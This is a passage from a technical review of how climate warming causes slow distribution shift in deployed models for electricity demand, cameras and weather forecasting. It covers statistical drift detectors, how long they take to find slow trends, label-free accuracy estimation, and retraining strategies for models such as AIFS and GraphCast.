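Demand models predict how much electricity a region will use over the next hours or days. Demand is lowest in mild weather and rises in cold and heat, so warming reduces the need for heating and increases the need for cooling. Warming would be a covariate shift if the curve linking temperature to demand stayed fixed, but the curve changes as people buy air conditioners and install solar panels, or as new factories and data centres connect to the grid.

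These other changes can easily be larger than the effect of warming. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) uses hourly demand in Texas from 2018 to 2025, which grew by about 1.7% a year. At that rate, demand would rise by about 18% in ten years. If each extra degree raised demand on a hot afternoon by 3%, warming at the global rate of 0.27 K per decade would add about 0.8% over the same period.

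A model that uses the previous day's demand as an input will adjust to much of that growth without retraining. Operators can also update a model continually, which *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) lists as one way to limit the loss of accuracy over time. Both methods correct for growth and climate together, so a stable error in a working system is weak evidence of how fast either is changing.

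Researchers often test demand models on extreme weather instead. The Texas test period includes an Arctic outbreak in January 2024 and a heat dome that summer. But the training data include Winter Storm Uri, the severe freeze of February 2021, so the 2024 cold was probably within the range of conditions the model was trained on.

Results for extreme weather also depend on how a study defines an extreme. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) defines a heat wave as at least three days with maximum temperatures above the 95th percentile for that calendar month. A warm spell in April can qualify even though it is cooler than the ordinary July days in the model's training data. The paper also calculates the percentile from the full 2015–2023 record, including the test years. Such tests are useful for planning, but a good score on them does not prove that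 a model can handle temperatures absent from its training data.

### Cameras on roads, drones and trees

Driving systems use cameras to find people, vehicles and lanes. Drone operators use similar models to count trees or livestock, and ecologists use them to identify animals in photos from cameras fixed to trees. Warming changes the scene around these objects through less snow, earlier leaves, drier grass and more smoke. The correct label for a pedestrian doesn't change when the hedge behind them leafs early, so most of this is covariate shift, though thick smoke can hide the object altogether.

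Researchers often study such changes by training a model on summer images and testing it on winter ones. The difference between the seasons recurs every year and is much larger than the change in an average summer or winter over a decade. A model that fails the test may work well for years if its developers add winter images to the training data. A poor score therefore shows that the model is sensitive to snow or bare branches, but not how fast it will get worse.

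Warming could improve a model's average accuracy. Suppose a model trained on all seasons is right about 95% of snow-free images and 85% of snowy ones. If snowy days fall from 60 to 40 a year, its average accuracy rises from 93.4% to 93.9%. If the place also gains 20 days of smoke, on which the model is right only 75% of the time, the average falls to 92.8%. The result depends on which conditions become more common, which a single comparison of summer with winter cannot show.

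Seasonal tests can also miss new combinations of familiar things. Snowshoe hares turn white for the winter in response to shorter days, whether or not snow has fallen. Training data from past winters may include many pictures of white hares on snow and brown hares on bare ground. When snow arrives late, the model has to recognise a white hare on brown leaves, a case that a test on ordinary winter pictures would not include.

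The wildlife-camera study by Salaudeen and colleagues indirectly supports this concern, because the models with the best held-out accuracy tended to do worse on one unusual subset of the pictures. But the researchers tested the models at a new location, not in later years at the same one, so the result is about unfamiliar scenes in general.

For driving, the electric scooters and ageing sensors that Abrecht and colleagues warn about may cause more drift than climate change. A car stays on the road for perhaps 15 years. In that time the global climate warms by about 0.4 K at the present rate, while new kinds of vehicle appear and the camera's lens gets scratched. A test that compared pictures from old and new cars would mix the effects of all these changes, even if every picture showed the same street on the same date.

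## Which methods detect slow drift, and how long do they take?

If a model's temperature bias grows by 0.03 K a year, about as fast as the world is warming, a statistical test will typically need one to three decades of error records to detect the trend reliably. Monitors that track only the inputs can raise an alarm sooner, but they can't show whether the model's predictions have become worse.

### Comparing two samples

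The simplest drift detectors compare a reference sample, such as the training data, with a recent one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for one variable. For every value x, it takes the share of each sample that is at or below x, then finds the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures D, the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. If both samples hold n independent values from the same distribution, D exceeds 1.36 × √(2/n) only about 5% of the time, so a larger D counts as drift.

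Detecting a small shift requires large samples. Suppose that daily temperatures, with the seasonal cycle removed, have a standard deviation of 3 K and warm by 0.3 K, which takes ten years at 0.03 K a year. The true gap D is then only 0.04, and the threshold falls that low only when each sample has about 2,300 values, or more than six years of daily data. The samples must cover even longer periods because neighbouring days have similar weather. If only every fifth day adds new information, each sample must cover more than 30 years.

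A model with many inputs needs a separate KS test for each, which makes a false alarm more likely. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each test needs stronger evidence to signal drift.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables at once. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that equals 1 when two data points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, use

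k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The discrepancy is then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different points from the reference sample, and y and y′ are different points from the new one. If the distributions match, points are as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. MMD can also detect a change in how variables combine, such as more hot days with dry soil, which KS tests run on each variable separately would miss.

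MMD is no better at finding small shifts, however. For one normally distributed variable, with the kernel width σ equal to the variable's standard deviation, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation produces about a ninetieth of the MMD² that a shift of a full standard deviation does. Tan and colleagues say that MMD handles many variables well but takes too long to compute on very large samples, which are needed to detect slow drift.

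### Detectors that run continuously

A running detector updates its result with each new value. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up how far a model's errors exceed their normal level:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − μ₀ − k)

Here e_t is the mean error in year t, counted as positive in the direction of the suspected bias, and μ₀ is its normal level. The allowance k keeps small fluctuations from accumulating. CUSUM raises an alarm when S_t passes a threshold h.

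The allowance also delays the response to slow drift. A common choice sets the allowance k to half the standard deviation of the noise and the threshold h to five times it. If that standard deviation is 0.5 K, the allowance is 0.25 K and the threshold is 2.5 K. With a bias that grows by 0.03 K a year, the average error stays within the allowance for about eight years, and only then does the sum start to climb steadily. The drift alone would carry the sum past the threshold in year 21, when the bias has reached 0.63 K, but chance fluctuations would move the alarm by several years. A smaller allowance would detect the drift sooner but cause more false alarms.

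The Page–Hinkley test is similar, but compares each error with the average ē_i of all the errors so far:

m_t = Σ_{i≤t} (e_i − ē_i − k)

The Page-Hinkley test raises an alarm when its running sum, m_t, rises more than h above its lowest value to date. The test compares each error with the running average, so an operator doesn't need to know the normal error in advance. But under a steady trend the average rises half as fast as the error, which hides half of the drift. With the same allowance and drift, the sum starts to climb after about 18 years, compared with eight when the normal error is known in advance.

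ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of n recent values between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. It tries different ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than

ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The setting δ limits false alarms.

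Suppose ADWIN monitors a land-cover classifier with δ = 0.002 and a window of 10,000 checked labels. It then detects a change between the two halves of the window only if their error rates differ by at least 5.8 percentage points. Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 1.8 million labels. A version that uses the measured variance of the errors needs fewer, but still hundreds of thousands.

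### Moving references and seasonal alarms

The choice of reference data can hide slow drift completely. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) describes running comparisons against either a fixed reference, which is always the same old data, or a moving reference, which is the period just before the current one. With a moving reference, if a variable drifts by b a year, two neighbouring windows of W years differ by b × W, however long the model has been in use. For two-year windows and a drift of 0.03 K a year, the difference is 0.06 K in both the fourth year and the fortieth.

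A reference that gradually forgets old data has the same weakness. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that such a reference trails a steady trend by a constant (n_eff − 1) × v, where n_eff is the effective length of its memory and v is the change per step. With a five-year memory, the gap is 0.12 K.

When new data is compared with a fixed reference, the gap keeps growing, so slow drift eventually sets off an alarm whether or not it does any harm. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, found this with 1.37 million loans from an 11-year period. Natural drift alone pushed the combined warning score to its maximum in later years, so the score could not reflect further damage, though the underlying measurements still showed the difference. Solozobov also cites a study of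 supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. An operator with a large sample should therefore base the alarm on the size of the change as well as its statistical significance.

Seasons also cause false alarms if a KS test compares a single month with a whole-year reference. Comparing each month with the same calendar month in the reference solves this, but twelve independent tests at the 5% level give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The operator could instead subtract each calendar month's reference average from the data and run a single test on the differences. That test uses more data, but opposite changes in different seasons could cancel out.

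### How detectors perform on gradual change

In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) give slow climate change as an example of incremental drift. A steadily warming climate never reaches a stable new state, but they note that the new state must stay stable for some time before a detector can distinguish it from noise.

Detectors often miss even much faster changes. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors, including CUSUM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN, on 16 data streams using default settings. The detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. On one gradual stream, ADWIN missed 20–40% of the drifts and CUSUM missed 30–60%, depending on which classifier's errors they monitored. ADWIN took only about 400 to 600 cases on average to detect the drifts it did find there, so even the "gradual"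 changes in this test were large enough to show up quickly.

Benchmarks can also allow long delays. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts the permitted delay from the end of a gradual change and accepts any alarm during the change. Warming will probably not end within a model's working life, so under this rule a detector could take decades to raise an alarm and still be scored as on time.

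### How long does it take to find a trend?

An operator can also test for a trend directly. Suppose that the mean error in year t is

e_t = a + b·t + noise

where b is the drift per year and the noise is independent from year to year, with a standard deviation of s. Fitting a straight line to T years of errors gives an estimate of b with a standard error of

SE = s / √Σ(t − t̄)² ≈ s × √(12/T³)

because the squared distances from the middle year t̄ add up to about T³/12. A test at 5% significance raises an alarm when the estimated slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a 90% chance of an alarm (90% "power"), the true slope must be another 1.28 standard errors further out, so b = 3.24 × SE. Solving for T gives

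T ≈ 2.29 × (3.24 s/b)^(2/3) years

If the bias grows by b = 0.03 K a year and the year-to-year noise s is 0.5 K, the detection time T is about 33 years, by which time the bias has grown by 1 K. If s is 0.1 K, T is about 11 years and the bias has grown by 0.3 K. When T is this short, having to estimate s as well adds about another year.

The smaller value of s is optimistic because it assumes a full year of independent daily errors. Weather patterns last for days, so errors on nearby days are correlated, and a bias may appear in only one season. If daily errors have a standard deviation of 2 K and a 90-day winter contains the equivalent of only 16 independent errors, the winter mean has a standard deviation of 0.5 K.

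The drift may also be slower. AIFS's ten-day forecasts for the simulated 2049 imply a drift of 0.07 K per decade, and at that rate detection would take about 30 years even if s were 0.1 K.

### Pooling regions and allowing for correlated noise

Averaging the errors from N regions reduces the noise, but by much less if the regions share the same weather. If every pair of regions has a correlation of ρ, the average has a variance of

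s² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The table gives the detection time in years when every region has s = 0.5 K and a drift of 0.03 K a year.

| Regions | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 10 | 15 | 21 |
| 100 | 7 | 19 |

With correlated errors, going from 10 regions to 100 shortens detection time by only two years, and adding more regions never brings it below about 19 years. Pooling also assumes that the regions drift in the same direction. A pooled test would have missed GraphCast's opposite drifts over land and the tropical oceans in the simulated 2049.

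Noise can also carry over from one year to the next, for example because an El Niño event spans two calendar years. If neighbouring years have a correlation of φ that fades steadily with distance, the detection time increases by a factor of about

[(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)]^(1/3)

With φ = 0.3, detection takes 40 years instead of 33. If an operator ignores the correlation, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate will have a rate of about 15%.

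A second model can remove some of the noise. Suppose a physics-based model forecasts the same days, and its yearly mean errors have the same variance as the AI model's and a correlation of r with them. The difference between the two then has a standard deviation of

s × √[2(1 − r)]

With r = 0.9, this cuts the detection time from 33 years to 19. Going from 0.5 K to 0.1 K would require r = 0.98. The physics-based model must also stay on the same version, since an upgrade could look like drift in the AI model.

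### Why inputs alone cannot reveal every failure

All of these trend tests need labels. Operators without them often monitor the inputs and the model's outputs instead, but no statistical method can make such a monitor sensitive to every failure. A fixed model's outputs follow entirely from its inputs, so whatever the monitor calculates depends only on P(X). If P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not, then

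P(alarm after the change) = P(alarm before the change)

and the monitor raises alarms only at its usual false-alarm rate. New air conditioners, for example, change electricity demand but not the weather data that feed a demand model.

Solozobov confirmed this with the loan data by changing only the labels. None of the label-free measures changed in any period. That result is guaranteed because these measures don't use the labels, so it is a check on the software more than new evidence.

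Environmental change usually affects the inputs too. An earlier spring, for example, makes a wood greener on a given date, which an input monitor can detect. But the monitor can't show how much of the change is harmful. Climate agencies already report rising temperatures every year, so operators of weather models mainly need to know how the warming affects their models' errors.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

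Several methods try to estimate the harm by adding an assumption. A classifier usually gives a probability for each class. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the average of the highest one estimates the accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (1/N) Σ max_y p(y|xᵢ)

If a model's confidence is well calibrated, a fall in average confidence from 90% to 85% suggests a five-point loss of accuracy. But a shift can also ruin the calibration, as simulated cloud did in tests by Lehmann and colleagues.

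Importance weighting uses old labelled cases instead, and gives more weight to those that have become more common:

estimated error = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_ref(x)

If a camera now records 40 snowy days a year instead of 60, each old snowy picture gets a weight of two-thirds. This reweighting works for covariate shift but fails if P(Y|X) changes. It also can't estimate errors in conditions missing from the old data, such as thick smoke at a site that never had any.

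Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between plausible versions of a classifier. Their method, D3M, trains a network whose last layer produces a range of possible scores for each class instead of a single set. From these scores it draws K alternative sets of answers for a batch of m inputs, and measures how often each set differs from the model's normal answers ȳ:

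disagreement_k = (1/m) Σ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

The bracketed expression is 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they agree. D3M keeps the largest disagreement among the K sets. Before deployment, it repeats this on many batches of familiar data to find the normal range. After deployment, it raises an alarm if the disagreement on a new batch exceeds a chosen high percentile of that range.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets whose shifts were known to reduce accuracy, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

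| Shift | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A new collection of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Results for the heart patients varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases. In another test, the team trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and monitored it every six months afterwards. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. This shows that D3M has some resistance to harmless drift over time, but not that it can detect a slow decline. D3M uses only inputs, so it cannot detect a change that affects only P(Y|X).

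### Telling a changed climate from a faulty instrument

Recorded inputs can change because the world has changed or because the data is faulty. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two causes need different estimates, even when the recorded values look alike. Its example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. Low recorded activity may mean that customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also mean that a database fault has replaced some activity counts with zero, in which case the zeros are not evidence of what the customers intend to do.

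The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score. Importance weighting treats the shift as a real change in behaviour. Optimal transport matches new cases with old labelled ones and copies their labels, treating the shift as a change only in how the data were recorded.

| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
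| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both causes were present, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two changes separately on old labelled data. They first apply the known fault to the old records, for example by deleting the same share of values. They then reweight the records to match the new population, using only variables that the fault did not affect. Finally, they run the model on these records and score it against the old labels. In tests with missing values in the customer data, this method's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change.

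An operator of a land-cover map could do the same after a satellite agency adds an offset to its pixel values. Applying the offset to old labelled images would show how much accuracy the model loses from that change alone. But the method needs a record of what changed in the data, and it assumes that the link between the reweighted variables and the answers has not changed. In a twelve-week demonstration, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the team could not establish.

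Separate monitors on a model's inputs and outputs can also help to find the cause. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, tested this on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Noise from a degraded camera changed the images but not the distribution of steering errors, while a new airport changed both. A network tries to tell new data from old, and the monitor calculates

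M_n = e^(S_n) / [(1 + e)/2]^n

where S_n is the number of correct guesses in n attempts. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess, and the chance that M ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The monitor took about 15 steps on average to find the degraded camera and 22 to find the new airport.

This version would miss slow drift. M tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time, but even the best classifier is right only 52% of the time when a single normally distributed variable has shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation. A more sensitive setting could detect that shift, but would typically need about 5,800 independent observations.

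### Tests on satellite and aerial images

*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) introduces TARDIS, a method for finding satellite images that differ from a model's training data. TARDIS collects the model's internal activations for known and unknown images and clusters them by similarity. It labels unknown images "out-of-distribution" if their cluster contains very few known ones, then trains a simple classifier to separate out-of-distribution images from the rest.

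The team tested TARDIS in 17 setups: seven with new places, times or disasters, and ten with a land-cover class the model had never seen. In 13 of them, its ROC-AUC was not significantly lower than that of a version trained with the true labels. Its scores ranged from 0.56 for unseen highways, barely better than guessing, to 1.00 for unseen seas and lakes.

Only one setup tested a change over time. It used images from before and after a wildfire in Portugal, and TARDIS scored 0.95. A wildfire transforms a landscape within days, so this result is little evidence of how well TARDIS detects slow drift. Ekim and colleagues say the clusters need periodic updates. If an operator adds recent images to the known set during those updates, slow drift will become part of the reference.

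TARDIS may be more useful for finding places where a model is unreliable. When the team tested it at 1,200 random locations with a model that maps farm fields, it flagged mostly deserts and polar regions. They estimate it could screen all of mainland Africa in less than four hours on one graphics processor.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (November 2026) compared three open-source monitoring tools. They trained three classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others. Accuracy fell by 4.6 to 9.3 percentage points on one and 7.4 to 13.8 on the other.

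Almansour and Tonguz tested Alibi-Detect and NannyML, which compare a window of images with a reference, using windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. The detection rate, the share of shifted windows that a tool flagged, generally rose with window size. One of Alibi-Detect's tests, Cramér–von Mises, had a consistently high rate even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance had a low rate in small windows. The detection rate does not measure false alarms, so it cannot show which tool an operator should prefer.

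PyTorch-OOD scores each image separately, which is faster but less accurate. For the shift that caused the largest loss, its methods had ROC-AUC scores between 0.71 and 0.77. A threshold that caught 95% of the shifted images would also have flagged 83–88% of the familiar ones.

These results are encouraging for large, sudden shifts, such as a move to a new region or camera, but slow drift is much harder to detect with such small windows. Even against a very large reference sample, a KS test on 64 independent values can reliably detect only shifts larger than about 0.4 standard deviations. If daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 3 K and warm by 0.03 K a year, a shift that large would take more than 40 years.

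### A decline without a reliable alarm

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated a known, slow change in P(Y|X). They built a simulator from a survey of technology workers and trained an XGBoost classifier to predict who had sought treatment for a mental-health condition. They then halved the strength of the link between having problems at work and seeking treatment over 20 steps, without changing the distribution of the inputs.

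The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. KS tests on its most important inputs detected no drift, and a monitor based on reconstructing the inputs from their main patterns never raised an alarm. Jensen–Shannon divergence did raise alarms, but they began when the classifier was still accurate and did not become more common as it got worse, so an operator could not have distinguished them from chance.

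A monitor that used labels did detect the decline. Lafrance and colleagues set it to raise an alarm when precision fell by more than five percentage points.

| Arrival of labels | First alarm |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Step 6 |
| One week late | Step 10 |
| One month late | None in 20 steps |
| One year late | None in 20 steps |

The last two rows look worse than they are because the whole simulation covers only about a month. A one-month label delay equals 18 steps, so those labels could not have caused an alarm before step 24. Even the first alarm was partly luck, because precision recovered at step 7 and did not stay below the limit until step 10.

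Late labels generally postpone the alarm by the length of the delay. The detector in *What Changed?* (2026) found a change in P(Y|X) after 1,300 cases with immediate labels, 2,300 when labels came 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 cases late. The delay did not affect its detection of changes in the inputs. If a slow trend takes 11 years to find with immediate labels, labels that arrive three years late increase the wait to 14 years.

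### A monitoring design

Only labels can reveal a change in P(Y|X), so a monitoring programme should start with a steady supply of them. A weather service can get them from independent thermometers. The operator of a land-cover map can check a fixed set of sites every year, using the same label definitions. If a map's accuracy starts at 90% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a year, detecting the decline would take about 28 years with 500 independent checks a year, or about 13 years with 5,000. Returning to the same sites could shorten both times, because differences between sites would add less noise.

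The main test should check for a trend in the mean error, separately for each season and each group of regions likely to drift in the same direction. It should compare the model's errors with those of a second fixed model. For weather models, the operator can run both on past years instead of waiting for new data, though errors on the training years may be misleadingly small.

Input monitors are better suited to sudden faults than to slow drift. They can compare each month with the same month in a fixed reference, and raise an alarm only if the change is large enough to matter. Records of new sensors, software and label definitions help the operator find the cause.

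Each report should also state how much drift the test could have missed. After ten years with s = 0.1 K, a trend test reliably detects only drift faster than about 0.04 K a year, so a bias of almost 0.4 K could have built up without an alarm. With s = 0.5 K, the bias could be almost 2 K.

The operator can also estimate in advance how much change the model can tolerate. Lafrance and colleagues did this by weakening one link until precision fell below 0.70. In the wood-and-wheat example, the model reached its limit when leaf-out came 4.5 days earlier, a shift that would take about 22 years at two days a decade. Errors become more common long before then, so the operator should schedule a full retest much sooner, even if no detector has raised an alarm.

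## How can a model be kept in step with the climate?

Developers usually keep an AI weather model current by training it further on recent data. This often makes its forecasts more accurate, but the main experiments cannot show how much of the gain comes from adapting to a warmer climate, because newer data also bring better observations, a changed analysis system and more examples. Developers can instead choose inputs that warming changes less, train on simulated warm climates, or steer a trained model while it runs. There is much less evidence from real forecasts that these methods work.

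### Old examples and recent ones

Adding each new year to the training data slows the ageing of the data but doesn't stop it. If a developer retrains a model from scratch at the start of year Y on everything since 1979, the average example is (Y − 1979)/2 years old, and that age grows by half a year every year. At the start of 2026, it is 23.5 years. In a place that warms by 0.03 K a year, the examples are then on average about 0.7 K colder than the current climate.

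Keeping only the latest W years holds the average age at W/2, but a short record gives a noisier estimate of what is normal. If a place warms by b a year and its yearly mean temperature varies with a standard deviation of s, the expected squared error in estimating its present mean from the last W years is

(bW/2)² + s²/W

The typical error is smallest when W = (2s²/b²)^(1/3). With b = 0.03 K and s = 0.5 K, the best window is about eight years, and the error is 0.21 K. Using all 47 years since 1979 raises the error to 0.71 K.

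But eight years of data is far too little for a network to learn how storms develop, so developers often train in two stages. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the network first learns from ERA5 to predict the weather six hours ahead. The second stage, called fine-tuning, trains it to forecast up to 72 hours ahead from its own predictions. If fine-tuning uses only recent years, it can update the network's baseline for normal conditions while keeping most of what the network learned about how weather systems move.

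One test suggests the oldest years matter little in this scheme. Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026), in *Representing the surface ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, needed ocean data that begin in 1993, so they checked what AIFS would lose without the earlier years. They trained one version on 1979–2022 and another on 1993–2022, then fine-tuned both on 2016–2022. In forecasts for the second half of 2023, the two were equally accurate in the Northern Hemisphere and differed slightly in the Southern. Hahner and colleagues attribute the similarity to the fine-tuning, which strongly influences the final model. But they compared pressure patterns about 5.5 km up, so the test could have missed a small temperature bias near the ground.

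### Experiments with newer data

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues ran the first well-known test of newer training data in the GraphCast paper, *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*. They trained four versions of the model from scratch on data that began in 1979 and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, then tested all four on 2021. The version trained through 2020 gave better forecasts than the one trained through 2017, and the team speculated that it had captured recent weather trends. It may also have benefited from having three more years of data, or from the better observing system that produced the data for those years.

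*Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* separates some of these causes with a control run. That run used ERA5 data for the same dates as the Canadian data (July 2019 to December 2021), so the network received recent data without a new analysis system. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the 2023 RMSE for the height at which pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. Each column compares forecasts that start from the same kind of data.

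| Forecast length | Tuned to Canadian analyses | Tuned to recent ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39% lower | 9% lower |
| 5 days | 18% lower | about the same |
| 10 days | 2% lower | 9% higher |

Most of the Canadian gain therefore came from matching the new analysis system. Recent data alone improved accuracy for about three days and reduced it after that. The paper attributes the reduction to overfitting, because accuracy rose most within the fine-tuning period and only part of the gain lasted into 2022 and 2023.

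The control also suggests that warming does not explain the fine-tuned GraphCast's advantage. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned version had trained on 2018, but the fine-tuned version had most recently trained on a climate much closer to that year's. If warming were the explanation, the fine-tuned version should have done better in 2018 too, and it did not. The paper suggests instead that fine-tuning helps because recent analyses contain information from new observations, though it calls this weak evidence.

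A larger gain appeared in a 2026 experiment that combined AIFS with ECMWF's physics-based model. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, let the physics-based model run as usual but pulled its large-scale temperatures and winds towards an AIFS forecast. For each of these quantities X, they added a term to the equations:

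rate of change of X = physics − (X − X_AIFS) / 12 hours

The pull acts only on patterns wider than about 2,000 km, and the physics-based model works out the smaller details.

Polichtchouk and colleagues fine-tuned one version of AIFS on ECMWF analyses from 2016–2020 and another on analyses from 2016–2023, then made 10-day forecasts for every day from June 2024 to February 2026. The newer version improved the combined system's skill by up to 10%, particularly in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. They recommend periodic retraining, but say they cannot separate the effect of more data from that of more recent data, because the newer version had eight years of analyses instead of five.

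Warming is unlikely to explain most of a 10% gain, because the world warms by only about 0.08 K in three years. The extra data and upgrades to ECMWF's analysis are more plausible causes. Comparing fine-tuning on 2016–2020 with fine-tuning on 2019–2023 would remove the difference in sample size, since both periods cover five years. Even without the three extra years of fine-tuning data, the combined system, which uses AIFS, consistently beat the physics-based model alone.

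### Retraining about once a year

ECMWF has so far replaced its AI models roughly once a year. Its *Integrated Forecasting System* dates the first operational AIFS to February 2025 and the ensemble version to July 2025. Version 2 of both followed on 12 May 2026, 15 and 10 months later. Google fine-tuned WeatherNext Gen, the successor to its GenCast model, separately for each forecast year. Two organisations are too few to establish a standard practice, and an agency that relies on a published network may keep the same version for much longer.

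ECMWF timed its May 2026 update of AIFS to an upgrade of its physics-based model rather than to changes in the climate. AIFS starts each forecast from an analysis that the physics-based model helps to produce, so upgrading that model changes AIFS's inputs at once. The upgrade, Cycle 50r1, linked the ocean and atmosphere more strongly and represented sea ice differently (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*). ECMWF found that the new analyses raised the first AIFS version's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%. By comparison, the 0.35 K cold bias in the earlier example, equal to about 13 years of global warming, raised the RMSE by only 1.5%.

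An earlier upgrade to ECMWF's physics-based model changed the starting soil moisture, which helped cause "rain pox", blobs of unphysical rainfall that AIFS forecast far from any real weather system (ECMWF, 2026). Because of such effects, ECMWF released AIFS version 2 on the same day as Cycle 50r1 of the physics-based model.

The Canadian model held up better after an upgrade. Its fine-tuning data ended when Canada's weather service substantially changed its analysis in December 2021, yet in 2023 the model's forecasts were still more accurate than the service's own physics-based forecast throughout the lower atmosphere. A new analysis system therefore doesn't always require immediate retraining, but the operator has to test the old model on the new data to find out whether it does.

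### Inputs that keep their range

Retraining corrects a model only after the climate has moved. A developer can also describe the weather with variables that warming changes less. Tom Beucler and colleagues proposed such "climate-invariant" inputs in 2024, for example by replacing specific humidity with relative humidity. Specific humidity is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Relative humidity compares the vapour pressure e with its saturation value e_s at the air's temperature T:

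relative humidity = e / e_s(T)

The saturation value rises by about 12% between 30 °C and 32 °C. If air near sea level warms by those two degrees and its relative humidity stays at 70%, its specific humidity rises from 18.7 to 21.0 grams per kilogram. A network trained on specific humidities up to 19 grams per kilogram must then extrapolate, but one that takes relative humidity as its input still receives 70%.

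A model can still give the wrong answer when its input is familiar. The warmer air contains about 12% more water, so the same updraught could produce about 12% more rain. If relative humidity were the only input, switching to it would replace a covariate shift with a concept shift. The developer also needs to supply the temperature, or use a physical formula to convert the network's output into an amount of water. Relative humidity can change too, for example where the land dries out.

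Yermakov and colleagues applied a similar idea to ACE by subtracting the global mean temperature, but this changed the network's outputs as well as its inputs.

Warmer places can also provide examples of the conditions that colder places may face in the future. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes the snow component of CliMA, a climate model that combines physical equations with learned parts. The component learns how snow depends on conditions such as temperature, humidity and precipitation, and physical constraints make it conserve water and energy. Its developers expect today's range of latitudes and altitudes to cover the conditions that snow will meet in a warmer world. This approach is less useful for the hottest places, because there are no warmer places to learn from.

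Similarly, a classifier for satellite maps could take the heat accumulated since 1 January as an input instead of the date, so that an early spring would differ less from the training data. This would help only to the extent that leaf-out follows accumulated heat, and in many trees it also depends on winter cold and day length.

### Training on simulated climates

A physics-based model can supply examples of climates that nobody has observed. Beucler and colleagues describe ACE2-SOM, which couples the ACE2 emulator to a simple ocean. It was trained on simulations with present-day, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide, and then reproduced a simulation with three times the present level, including the frequency of extreme rainfall. This tested interpolation, because the new climate lay between two of the training climates.

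The emulator failed when researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide. Its atmosphere reached the temperature of the fully adjusted climate within about 90 days, although the ocean beneath it should have taken much longer to warm. In the training data, the ocean had already adjusted to each level of carbon dioxide, so the network could not learn the separate effects of carbon dioxide and ocean temperature. Clark and colleagues corrected this by adding simulations in which the two varied independently.

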